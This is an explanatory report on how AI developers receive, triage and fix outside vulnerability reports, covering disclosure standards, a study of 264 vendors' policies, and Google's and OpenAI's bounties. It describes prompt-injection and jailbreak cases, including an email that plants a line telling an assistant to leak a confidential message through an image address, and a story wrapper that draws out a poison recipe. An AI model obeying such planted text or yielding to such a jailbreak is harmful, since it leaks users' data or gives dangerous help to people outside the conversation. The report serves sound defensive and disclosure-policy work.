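# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure at AI developers: how outside security reports are received, sorted and fixed at high volume

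## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what changes when the flaw is in an AI model

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of privately reporting a flaw in a product to whoever can fix it, and agreeing with them on when to make the details public. It developed around ordinary software. For example, a researcher who finds that an online shop leaks its customers' addresses tells the shop, gives it time to fix the leak, and then publishes an account of what went wrong. Companies that build AI models use the same process for their chatbots and agents. They can receive reports from outsiders about their own products (inbound disclosure) and send reports about flaws they find in other people's software (outbound disclosure).

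A company that wants outsiders to report security flaws publishes a way to submit reports and a set of rules. This arrangement is called a vulnerability disclosure programme, or a bug bounty if the company pays for valid reports. The rules set the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw for which the company accepts or rewards reports. They often include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they follow the rules.

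Every report goes through intake, sorting, repair and publication, and any of these steps can hold up the process when the number of reports grows. If a company hires more people to read reports but keeps the same few engineers to make repairs, its backlog of confirmed, unfixed flaws will grow.

The fullest public account of the process is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, wrote the guide and still updates it online. The guide describes the work as repeatedly asking what to do about a flaw and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

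Two international standards also cover this process. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers receiving reports and publishing what users need to know about the remedy, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between. The European edition of the latter, *EN ISO/IEC 30111:2020* (CEN, 2020), divides the handling into preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release. ISO's draft of a new edition of 30111 adds "disclosure" to the title and widens the readership from vendors to anyone who handles vulnerabilities.

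### One report, from receipt to publication

Suppose a researcher paying a bill online notices an invoice number in the web address, changes the last digit, and sees another customer's invoice. She writes down the steps, explains what an attacker could gain, and looks for somewhere to send the report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies, recommends a security.txt file, a small text file on a website that lists its security contact. The guide also recommends a reply within a set time, such as two or three business days, and a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or leak it by accident. Some reports stall at this stage because the vendor isn't ready to receive them. CERT/CC often meets such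 vendors, including small or new companies and experienced engineering firms that have put their products on a network without rethinking how they check those products.

The analyst who opens the report first checks whether it is in scope. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* points out that nobody needs to judge the credibility of a report that would be out of scope even if true. If the report is in scope, the analyst tries to reproduce the flaw. The invoice flaw takes two test accounts and a few minutes, while harder cases need virtual machines, a test network and a debugger. When an attempt fails, CERT/CC advises promptly telling the reporter what the analyst tried and putting the report in a wait state until more detail arrives, so a vague report can wait a long time.

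CERT/CC also tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it, because a little extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a good one. Signs that a report may be bad include raw tool output, misused technical terms and claims of dire impact from a flaw that was trivial to find. Poor grammar is not one of these signs, since many reporters are writing in a second language. Presuming credibility adds little work when bad reports are occasional, but a lot when most reports are bad.

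Then the analyst looks for an earlier report of the same flaw. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* places this check in the agency's first step. Argus' *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary of the handling standard's first edition, lists duplication as one of five reasons a report can leave the process at the verification stage. The other four are that the analyst cannot reproduce the bug, the product is obsolete, the bug has no security effect, or the bug is in a third party's code. In the last case the flaw is still real, and somebody has to find the third party.

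Developers cannot fix every flaw on the day it is reported, so each valid, new report needs a severity rating. CISA points suppliers to two aids. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its technical impact and how easy it is to exploit. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a CERT/CC method, the analyst answers a series of questions to decide how soon to act. The agencies warn against assuming that customers have followed the supplier's hardening advice, because that assumption makes almost any flaw look less severe. The invoice flaw would rate high because anyone with an account can exploit it and it exposes every customer. Triage consists of these steps, from scope to severity, and the choice of who should make the repair.

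The security team that receives a report rarely owns the affected code. Under ISO/IEC 30111, as summarised in Security Boulevard's *And Don't Forget ISO/IEC 30111* (2021), a product security incident response team passes the report to the division that makes the product and works with it on the remedy, while customer support sends out the advisories. Reports are easily lost in this handover. CISA and its partners tell suppliers to measure how hard it is to find the right development team and how quickly that team responds, which suggests that both can be problems.

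The developers now add the missing check, so that the site shows an invoice only to the customer it belongs to. They should also search for the same mistake elsewhere, such as on receipts or delivery notes. The researcher then tests the fix, since she knows the attack best. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists confirming the fix as the reporter's only task during remediation.

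Neither CERT/CC's phases nor those of ISO/IEC 30111 include paying a bounty. Bounties create disputes, because when a company pays by severity, the researcher has a reason to argue for a higher rating and the company has a reason to keep it low. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, note that earlier research repeatedly found bug hunters complaining of delayed responses, disputes over severity and too little feedback.

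Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, the cause, the fix and, with her consent, the researcher. For software that customers install, the advisory also includes a CVE identifier, a public number they can use to look up the vulnerability. Customers must still install the patch, and many are slow to do it. The billing company avoids this delay because it runs its own site, so every customer has the fix once the company changes the server. A company that serves an AI model from its own computers also avoids the delay, but one that has released the model's weights for download does not.

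### Why private reports come with a deadline

Nothing in this process compels the researcher to stay quiet. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires US federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, notes that anyone who knows of a vulnerability can publish it at any time without notice. A disclosure policy therefore has to offer terms that the researcher prefers to publishing right away.

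Some researchers have preferred full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw immediately. They argue that attackers may already know of the flaw, that users can protect themselves only against dangers they have heard of, and that vendors move faster when customers are watching. Users can sometimes act on a warning. In 2004, CERT/CC advised people to use a different browser while the most popular one had an unfixed vulnerability, advice that was controversial at the time. More often, users can do nothing, and CERT/CC argues that a public warning without a remedy then gives attackers the advantage until a remedy exists.

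Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is out, or even afterwards, forces attackers who have not heard of it to find it themselves, but this protection is unreliable. Other people find the same flaw independently. Secrets also leak, especially when they last a long time or many parties share them. A silent fix, which the vendor releases without mentioning the flaw, reaches fewer machines because customers see no reason to hurry. And a vendor who can count on silence can delay the repair indefinitely.

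Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between full disclosure and secrecy. The reporter first tells the recipient about the flaw privately, which answers the objection to full disclosure. To answer the objection to secrecy, the reporter may publish the flaw after a disclosure window, a period in which the recipient can fix it. CERT/CC traces written versions of the process to a 2002 proposal by Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal and a 2004 framework from a US advisory council, followed later by the ISO standards. CISA and its partners don't prescribe how long the window should be, and say it may be a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation.

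Disclosure embargoes can also end early. Once a flaw becomes publicly known, CERT/CC wants everyone involved to end the embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have, and it recommends against punishing the suspected leaker. If a vendor has treated reporters so badly that approaching it privately is unworkable, CERT/CC still sees a benefit in public awareness of the flaw. It doesn't claim to have a formula for the right balance, and it calls disclosure a "wicked problem", meaning one with no clean solution because its requirements are incomplete and contradictory.

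Coordinated disclosure assumes that the recipient can remove the flaw before the disclosure deadline if it tries. That is a fair assumption for a missing check on a billing site, but often not for a flaw in a language model.

### What an AI model changes

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses nearly the same wording to define a flaw, but extends it to policies about safety and other undesirable effects. It defines an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Its definition of "vulnerability" is almost the same as its definition of "hazard", but security professionals use the first term and safety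 engineers use the second. The missing check on the billing site is a vulnerability, and a stranger downloading a thousand invoices through it is an incident. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine also has a flaw, and a hazardous one, even though no attacker is involved.

Reproduction changes most visibly. The invoice trick works every time, but a language model normally draws each next word at random, weighted by probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce the forbidden behaviour on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Reproducing a report therefore means estimating how often the attack works. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that an analyst sees no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An analyst who tries a one-in-twenty attack twenty times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it work, and needs 59 attempts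 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a one-in-a-hundred attack, the number is 299. "Could not reproduce" is a reasonable ground for closing an ordinary report, but here it may only mean that the analyst made too few attempts.

The rate also applies only to a particular set-up. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name alone is not enough information. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, with different modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To fix a flaw, developers need the version, the access route and sometimes, because of local law, the user's location. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues compared have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. An analyst who tests the wrong version can therefore measure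 a rate of zero that is accurate for that version but not for the one in the report.

A flaw in a model is also harder to repair. An engineer can fix the invoice flaw by adding the missing check to the code. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A large model has many billions of them, and there is usually no small group that an engineer can correct to remove a flaw. The company can train the model further, put filters around it or restrict what it can reach. Further training and filters typically make a failure rarer without ending it, and attackers can try again. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from one in twenty to one in a thousand, somebody who makes a thousand attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through. Retesting also leaves some uncertainty, because after 300 failed attacks in a row a tester can say with 95% confidence only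 that the remaining success rate is below about 1%.

CERT/CC faced an extreme version of this problem before chatbots were common. It published a note warning that every classifier trained by gradient descent is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model mislabels them. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce error. CERT/CC had no obvious party to coordinate with. The inventors of gradient descent had deployed nothing, the developers who had deployed such classifiers were too many to list, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a product contains one. CERT/CC concluded that the usual premise, that a product's vendor is best placed to fix it, may not hold for at least some AI flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) explores the same difficulty through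 a thought experiment in which machine-learning flaws receive CVE identifiers. A CVE record is most useful when it can name the affected products and versions, which are hard to list when the weakness comes from the training method.

### Three flaws in one chatbot

To see the differences, suppose a company whose chatbot can read a user's email receives three reports on the same morning.

In the first, a researcher has changed the conversation number in the web address and opened a stranger's chat. This is the same kind of flaw as the invoice one. Anyone with two test accounts can reproduce it on every attempt, its severity depends on how many people's chats are exposed, and a check on the server fixes it completely. The leaked text comes from an AI, but that doesn't change anyone's work.

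The second report describes a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The researcher sent a test account an email with a line telling the assistant to find a confidential message and put its contents into the web address of an image. When the chat window loaded the image, the contents went to the researcher's server. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and training makes it more likely to treat them differently but doesn't guarantee it.

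Reproducing this report therefore means measuring how often the model follows the planted line, with the same model version and connected tools. Severity depends on what the assistant can read, where it can send data, and whether the user has to click anything, much more than on what the model says. Training the model to ignore such lines only reduces how often it follows them, while stopping the chat window from loading images from unknown addresses blocks this particular route for leaking data even when the model does follow them. The model itself is still susceptible, though, and the next tool the company connects may open another route.

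The third report is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content its safeguards are meant to block. The researcher wrapped a request for a poison recipe in a story, and the chatbot supplied the recipe. The attacker here is the user, and no one else's data was exposed. To reproduce the flaw, the developer has to measure how often the jailbreak works, and someone has to judge whether each answer contains dangerous help or only sounds as if it does. For a poison, that person needs to know chemistry. CVSS gives little guidance on severity because it measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, and this jailbreak leaves all three intact. It is more useful to ask how much the answer adds to what a search engine would give, and whether the trick works for one request or for many. A jailbreak that works across many kinds of request is called universal.

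A company can respond to a reported jailbreak by training the model further or making its filters stricter. Either can usually block the reported prompt, such as a story that draws out dangerous chemistry instructions, but a new story may still work. Unlike adding a check to a billing site, making the filters stricter also involves a tradeoff. Some chemistry students with honest questions will be turned away, so the company has to choose how much usefulness to give up to make such attacks succeed less often.

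### The dispute over separate rules

Piao and colleagues describe two positions on whether AI flaws need their own disclosure rules. One is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit both the rules a model has inferred from data and generative abilities that traditional threat models leave out. The other, which they call outcome-oriented, is that the result matters more than the mechanism, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection.

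One argument for keeping the existing rules is practical. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, observes that too many organisations adopt machine learning without any idea of its weaknesses, and argues that applying ordinary disclosure policy to it would make them notice those weaknesses. A company with a working security team can begin at once, because it doesn't need a new way of classifying flaws to see that the email leak is serious.

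Those who want changes mostly accept that the ordinary process works for software. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) calls it effective there but argues that applying it directly to machine learning raises distinct difficulties. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends two changes. Disclosures now mainly inform vendors, and they should do more to inform a system's users. They should also include a working exploit more often, because defenders can check for an ordinary vulnerability without exploiting it but seem less able to do so with machine learning. CSET's reason is that machine learning systems tend to be tailored to their users. That is truer of a factory's camera system than of a chatbot that millions of people share, although two companies that build on the same model can still have quite different exposure once each has added its own instructions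 and tools.

The handling of one early report partly supports the reformers. Nicholas Boucher and colleagues told several providers of commercial language models that a single imperceptible character in the input could disrupt the models. According to Piao and colleagues, the researchers received little response, and most of the providers made no fix at that time. Written rules for AI flaws might have made someone responsible for the report. But software vendors have also ignored many reports of ordinary flaws, so the episode is weak evidence that the existing rules were at fault.

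In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of CERT urges AI researchers to learn what they can from the security field and "change it where it needs to be changed". She compares the moment with the arrival of industrial control systems and cloud computing, which also had to be brought into security practice.

The outcome-oriented view handles two of the three reports above well. The stranger's chat and the leaked email both break a security policy that any company would recognise, and existing rules cover them, provided that analysts learn to test how often a flaw occurs and to accept a partial remedy. The view doesn't settle the jailbreak. CERT/CC's definition allows for an implicit security policy, which could be stretched to include "the model must not explain how to make poison", but a researcher can't know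 whether a given company stretches it that far. The company has to write down which outputs count as flaws, which of them it wants to hear about and where to send them. Until it does, two people who report the same jailbreak to two developers can get opposite answers.

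## Which AI flaws 264 vendors accept in their disclosure policies

Most AI companies have not written down which AI flaws they want to hear about. In a study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these, 96 (36%) offered no way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. Those 48 mostly accepted reports about stolen data and stolen models, and mostly rejected reports of jailbreaks.

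### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The researchers chose companies from Gartner's product lists rather than by their marketing, because many companies advertise AI that their products barely use. Gartner is a market research firm whose clients use the lists to decide what to buy. The researchers used nine of its AI categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They counted each company once, under the category of its most central product, so a company that sells both a model and a coding assistant counts as a model provider. They left out companies that only install a chatbot on their website or sell AI consulting.

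The search for each of the 264 vendors covered security.txt files, three bounty platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr), search engines and the vendor's own site. These searches produced 168 policy documents. About 40% of the vendors run a bug bounty and 16% run a disclosure programme without payment. Another 21 vendors give only an email address or similar contact.

The researchers divided the 168 documents into 1,011 pieces under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. They also took 422 passages from the 48 vendors that mentioned AI and labelled each by its content, for example as an excluded category or a separate price. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest.

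Model providers had the most developed policies. Of these providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws or products, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

### What the policies accept and exclude

The policies contain 140 statements that accept or exclude a particular kind of AI flaw. The table gives Piao and colleagues' counts for nine of these kinds. Model extraction means copying a model's weights or design, data poisoning means corrupting its training data, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

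| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Broken authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

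These shares exclude vendors that never mention the flaw. Only three of the 264 vendors state that they accept jailbreak reports. The denominators are so small that one vendor changing its policy could double the share for hallucination. The paper gives that share as 17% in its introduction and 14% in its results, and the share for harmful output as both 45% and 42%. The counts support 14% and 45%.

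Vendors accept 29 of 32 flaws (91%) when they define them by the security rule an attacker breaks, such as the rule against reading another customer's data, but only 25 of 50 (50%) when they define them by what the AI feature produces. One attack can fit both descriptions. The leaked email in the previous section's example is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data, and a researcher's report is more likely to be in scope if it starts with the stolen data.

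Vendors rarely set separate rewards for AI flaws. Of the 33 bounty programs that publish rewards for them, 20 use the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine pay more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four pay less. None pays more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

Policies that mention AI are also more complete in other ways. They are more likely to include a commitment on response times (65%, against 31% of other policies) and some form of safe harbour (67%, against 18%). Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause this, since companies with experienced security teams tend to write longer policies, and those teams are also the most likely to have thought about AI. A commitment on response times can still mean little, because the commitments range from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible".

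### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 vendors they call proactive say something about how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively invite reports and explain what they want, often with test guides or examples. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaw types to an existing list with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time of the study, excluded AI issues from their bounties but offered another way to report them without a reward, such as a form or an email address.

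The 115 vendors in the silent profile have policies that do not address AI flaws, though they may still fix them. The coding tool Cursor's policy doesn't mention AI flaws, for example, but its developers have patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. For 49 of the silent vendors, the bounty platform that hosts their policy has added AI categories to its submission form, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" from a menu without knowing whether the vendor wants the report.

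The researchers call the other 103 vendors restrictive, but the label fits only the seven that explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for security reports of any kind, whether or not they concern AI. A refusal may also be temporary. The Brazilian bank Nubank, for example, describes reports about its language-model applications as "temporarily out of scope". The profile counts also don't match the headline figure, since 46 proactive vendors and seven refusers make 53, more than the 48 said to mention AI.

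### How the policies changed, and what they miss

The researchers compared archived versions of the 48 vendors' policies and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded attacks on its AI systems. They date the next to 2020, when Asana, which makes project-management software, began accepting prompt injections. That date is uncertain, because they give it as both March and June, and the term "prompt injection" came into general use only in 2022. Seven companies updated their policies in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. More than 57% of the changes concerned scope or eligibility, which suggests that vendors were still working out what to accept.

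Vendors were slow to name some attacks in their policies that researchers already knew well. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Before then, vendors may have accepted these reports under general rules or tested for the attacks themselves.

The researchers then compared the policies with 260 academic papers on AI security and with 320 incidents involving vendors in the sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Both the papers and the policies concentrated on technical attacks. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it over-represents failures that the public can see, such as a chatbot's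 racist answer, compared with those a company can fix quietly, such as a data leak. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but news coverage is unlikely to explain all of it.

The study's main limitation is that Piao and colleagues measured what vendors publish, not how vendors' analysts treat reports. As Cursor shows, a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix one. A vendor that lists prompt injection as eligible could also close every such report as impossible to reproduce. The researchers couldn't see the scope of ten private bounties. Their sample favours established products, and their preliminary look at smaller vendors suggests that few address AI flaws, so 18% is probably too high for the whole industry.

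Several large programmes have also changed since August 2025, when the study's data end. OpenAI now has separate bounties for security and safety flaws. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty for AI flaws, now also covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools. Google has opened a bounty just for its AI products. The sample contains only 11 statements about jailbreaks, so a few changes like these could noticeably alter the percentages.

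### How Google writes its scope

Google (2023) first published criteria for AI bug reports in October 2023, as part of a bounty for reports of ways to abuse its products. According to a March 2025 copy of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google accepted prompt injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or property. It also accepted injections into tools whose answers feed into decisions directly affecting other users. Extracting the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model counted only if they contained sensitive information. Jailbreaks and hallucinations that produced forbidden or false content in the reporter's own session did not count.

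Google applied similar conditions to other attacks. Reconstructing training data qualified if it exposed sensitive, non-public information. An adversarial example qualified if it reliably fooled a security control in a way an attacker could use, but not if it only produced a silly classification. Under these rules, the chatbot company in the previous section would accept the stranger's chat and the leaked email as security reports, but not the poison recipe.

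The same rules separate vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that Google needs to close, from abuse risks, which are features that people can misuse but that Google usually wants to keep. For example, a social app may let users upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. If the app doesn't limit these lookups, a spammer can upload millions of numbers and build a database of users. Removing the feature would take it away from everyone else, so the remedy is a quota. Google therefore paid for abuse reports according to the likelihood and impact of the abuse, from $100 for some of the lesser risks to $13,337 for the greatest.

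Piao and colleagues took their title from Google's remark that abuse risks are often inherent to product features, and they treat the remark as a reason for excluding content problems. This is a little unfair to Google, which made the remark in the rules of a programme that pays for reports of abuse risks and excluded jailbreaks in a separate line of the table.

Reports about AI products came in slowly at first. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received just over 140 in the first year, fewer than three a week, and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. Sorting was difficult even at this volume because staff could not always reproduce what a report described.

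In October 2025 Google moved AI reports out of the abuse programme and into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which combines abuse and security flaws in one reward table (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). A single panel now judges both and pays the highest reward available under either heading (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*), so researchers no longer lose money by filing a report under the wrong one.

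Google's top category is "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product do something its user did not ask for. Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* gives the example of hidden text that makes a Google Home unlock a door. A rogue action in a flagship product, such as Search, Gmail or the Gemini apps, earns a base reward of $20,000, and bonuses for novelty and a good report can raise that to $30,000. Google pays less for flaws in smaller products such as NotebookLM and for most other kinds of flaw. Model theft earns up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. By contrast, Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model critical, its highest severity level.

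News reports differed on whether Google still accepts prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists them among the exclusions, while heise online's *Google* lists injections that secretly change a victim's account among the qualifying flaws. Both can be right if Google pays for the harm rather than the technique. A researcher would then earn nothing for getting Gemini to follow a planted instruction unless it caused harm, such as unlocking a door.

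These rewards appear to be still in force in late 2026. Google's bounty changes that May concerned Android and Chrome (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, 2026). In October, Google stopped taking product reports in a separate programme, its open-source bounty (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

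Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will start automatically publishing some vulnerability reports, at least 30 days after the fix. The rule applies to reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty programme. Google has not said whether this covers the AI programme. If it does, the threshold would exclude model theft and the other lower-paying categories.

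Much of Google's reward money for AI flaws has gone to invited researchers. Google paid over $430,000 for such flaws between 2023 and October 2025. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the rewards from a single invitation-only event, held in Tokyo in April 2025, at over $400,000 for some 70 reports. The two totals may not cover exactly the same payments, but they suggest the open channel accounted for a small part of the spending. Rewards at the event averaged more than $5,000 per report, compared with roughly $360 in the programme's first year.

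### The argument over excluding jailbreaks and harmful output

Google sends complaints about content to the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn say this is because the button records the model version and the user's context, which the safety team needs to diagnose the behaviour. According to Génération-NT, Google also considers content problems unsuited to a one-off reward because they require long-term work across several disciplines.

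Among other vendors that exclude AI flaws, Piao and colleagues found that eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low and two said they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI, one of those two, argued that model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

The argument from impact is that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it. Microsoft (2023) applied the same test, excluding manipulated answers that only the attacker sees and rating those that reach other users as more severe. The test works well for a chatbot tricked into swearing but badly for the poison recipe, because the person at risk isn't a user of the chatbot. It comes from account security, where the victim normally has an account, so it doesn't account for harm to anyone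 else.

The difficulty of a complete fix also doesn't explain which flaws vendors accept. They can't fully remove jailbreaks or prompt injection from a model, but 10 of the 14 policy statements on prompt injection accept reports of it. A company can at least keep a prompt injection from reaching the data, whereas the harm from a jailbreak is the model's answer itself.

Google's stronger objection concerns duplicate reports. A bounty normally pays the first person to report a flaw, so someone must decide whether two reports describe the same one. Suppose one researcher gets the recipe by asking for a film script and another by asking for a bedtime story. If the company treats these as one flaw, the second researcher earns nothing, even if blocking the film script request doesn't block the bedtime story request. If it treats them as two, anyone with a program that rewrites prompts can submit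 hundreds of variants as separate flaws. Google adds that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. Paying for one may therefore leave almost as many to be found.

Another argument is that expecting a chatbot to refuse harmful requests demands more of its maker than software security ever did. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct abusive or false text. But AI companies advertise their chatbots' refusals as safeguards, so it is reasonable to want to tell them when those safeguards don't work.

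Excluding jailbreaks from rewards also gives researchers less reason to wait for a fix before publishing, and they may prefer the credit that comes from publication. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication and pays only if it has had time to fix the flaw. Its staff acknowledged in 2024 that researchers kept asking them to include jailbreaks, and planned grants for selected people to study how to rate jailbreaks and recognise duplicates.

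Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track harmful output through dedicated reporting channels and share the data with outside researchers, even if they keep it out of scope. That seems right for individual prompts, because a company learns more from the pattern across thousands of complaints than from paying for them one at a time. A bounty makes more sense for a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, because such methods are harder to find and each one reveals more about what the company needs to fix.

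## OpenAI's separate bounties for security and safety flaws

OpenAI runs two bug bounties. The first, opened in April 2023, pays for reports of security flaws in its products and systems. The second, opened on 25 March 2026, covers some of the AI flaws that the first excludes, mainly those that let attackers hijack an agent. OpenAI's staff can move a report between the two, which can change its maximum reward by tens of thousands of dollars.

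### The security bounty

OpenAI launched the security bounty with Bugcrowd, which manages the submissions and payments. It covers ordinary software flaws, such as the one in the first section that revealed a stranger's chat. TechTarget reported at the launch that the bounty also covers exposed API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a customer's account. Most rewards originally ran from $200 to $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000.

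Under OpenAI's rules from that period, an analyst first rates each report from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational) on Bugcrowd's scale. P5 reports earn no reward. OpenAI may change the rating if it judges the likelihood or impact differently, and it promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one.

Researchers may use only their own accounts and test only the systems in scope. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report the flaw immediately and delete their copies. They must also keep the flaw secret until OpenAI lets them publish, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Unlike an ordinary disclosure window, this target doesn't give researchers the right to publish when the 90 days run out.

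The rules exclude jailbreaks, hallucinations and anything else that concerns only what the model writes. OpenAI put these exclusions under a heading in capital letters telling researchers to stop and not skim, presumably because many had missed them. One exclusion covers running Python code in ChatGPT's sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code away from the rest of the system. Running code there is an intended feature, but it can look like a break-in. Anyone who claims to have escaped the sandbox must therefore include the output of a command that identifies the machine. OpenAI shows what that output looks like from inside the sandbox, so researchers can catch a mistaken claim before submitting it.

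OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, when it raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The latest published count, in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, was 409 a year later. OpenAI therefore went from rewarding about nine reports a month in the program's first two years to about 17 a month in the third. Higher rewards, more products and better tools for finding flaws could all have contributed. The totals exclude rejected reports, so they don't show how much reading OpenAI had to do for each valid one.

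Published response times are scarce. Fortune (2023) reported that soon after the launch, when OpenAI had accepted only 14 vulnerabilities, the company was confirming or rejecting reports within two hours on average. In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) aims only to acknowledge a report within three business days. Neither figure includes the time taken to fix a flaw.

OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. This makes sense for customers, who have nothing to install when OpenAI changes a server. But as a result, many flaws in ChatGPT's website become public only if OpenAI or the researcher writes about them.

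### The safety bounty

The safety bounty accepts flaws that could lead to abuse or harm even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Much of its scope concerns agents (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cases where an attacker's text makes an agent leak a user's data or take a harmful action, and cases where an agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale. Researchers may also test connections made through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools and data) if they respect the connected company's terms.

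The programme also pays for model outputs that reveal proprietary information about how OpenAI's models reason. It accepts reports of ways around account controls, such as evading a ban or bypassing the checks that block automated use. A flaw that lets a user reach data or features beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty instead.

Bugcrowd hosts both programmes, and OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams sort the reports together. They reroute a report according to its scope and which team owns the problem. In the earlier example of three flaws in one chatbot, the stranger's chat would go to the security bounty, and the leaked email would go to the safety bounty if the attack worked often enough. The poison recipe would go to neither, because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from both. It handles some jailbreaks in private campaigns, including one on biology that a later section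 covers.

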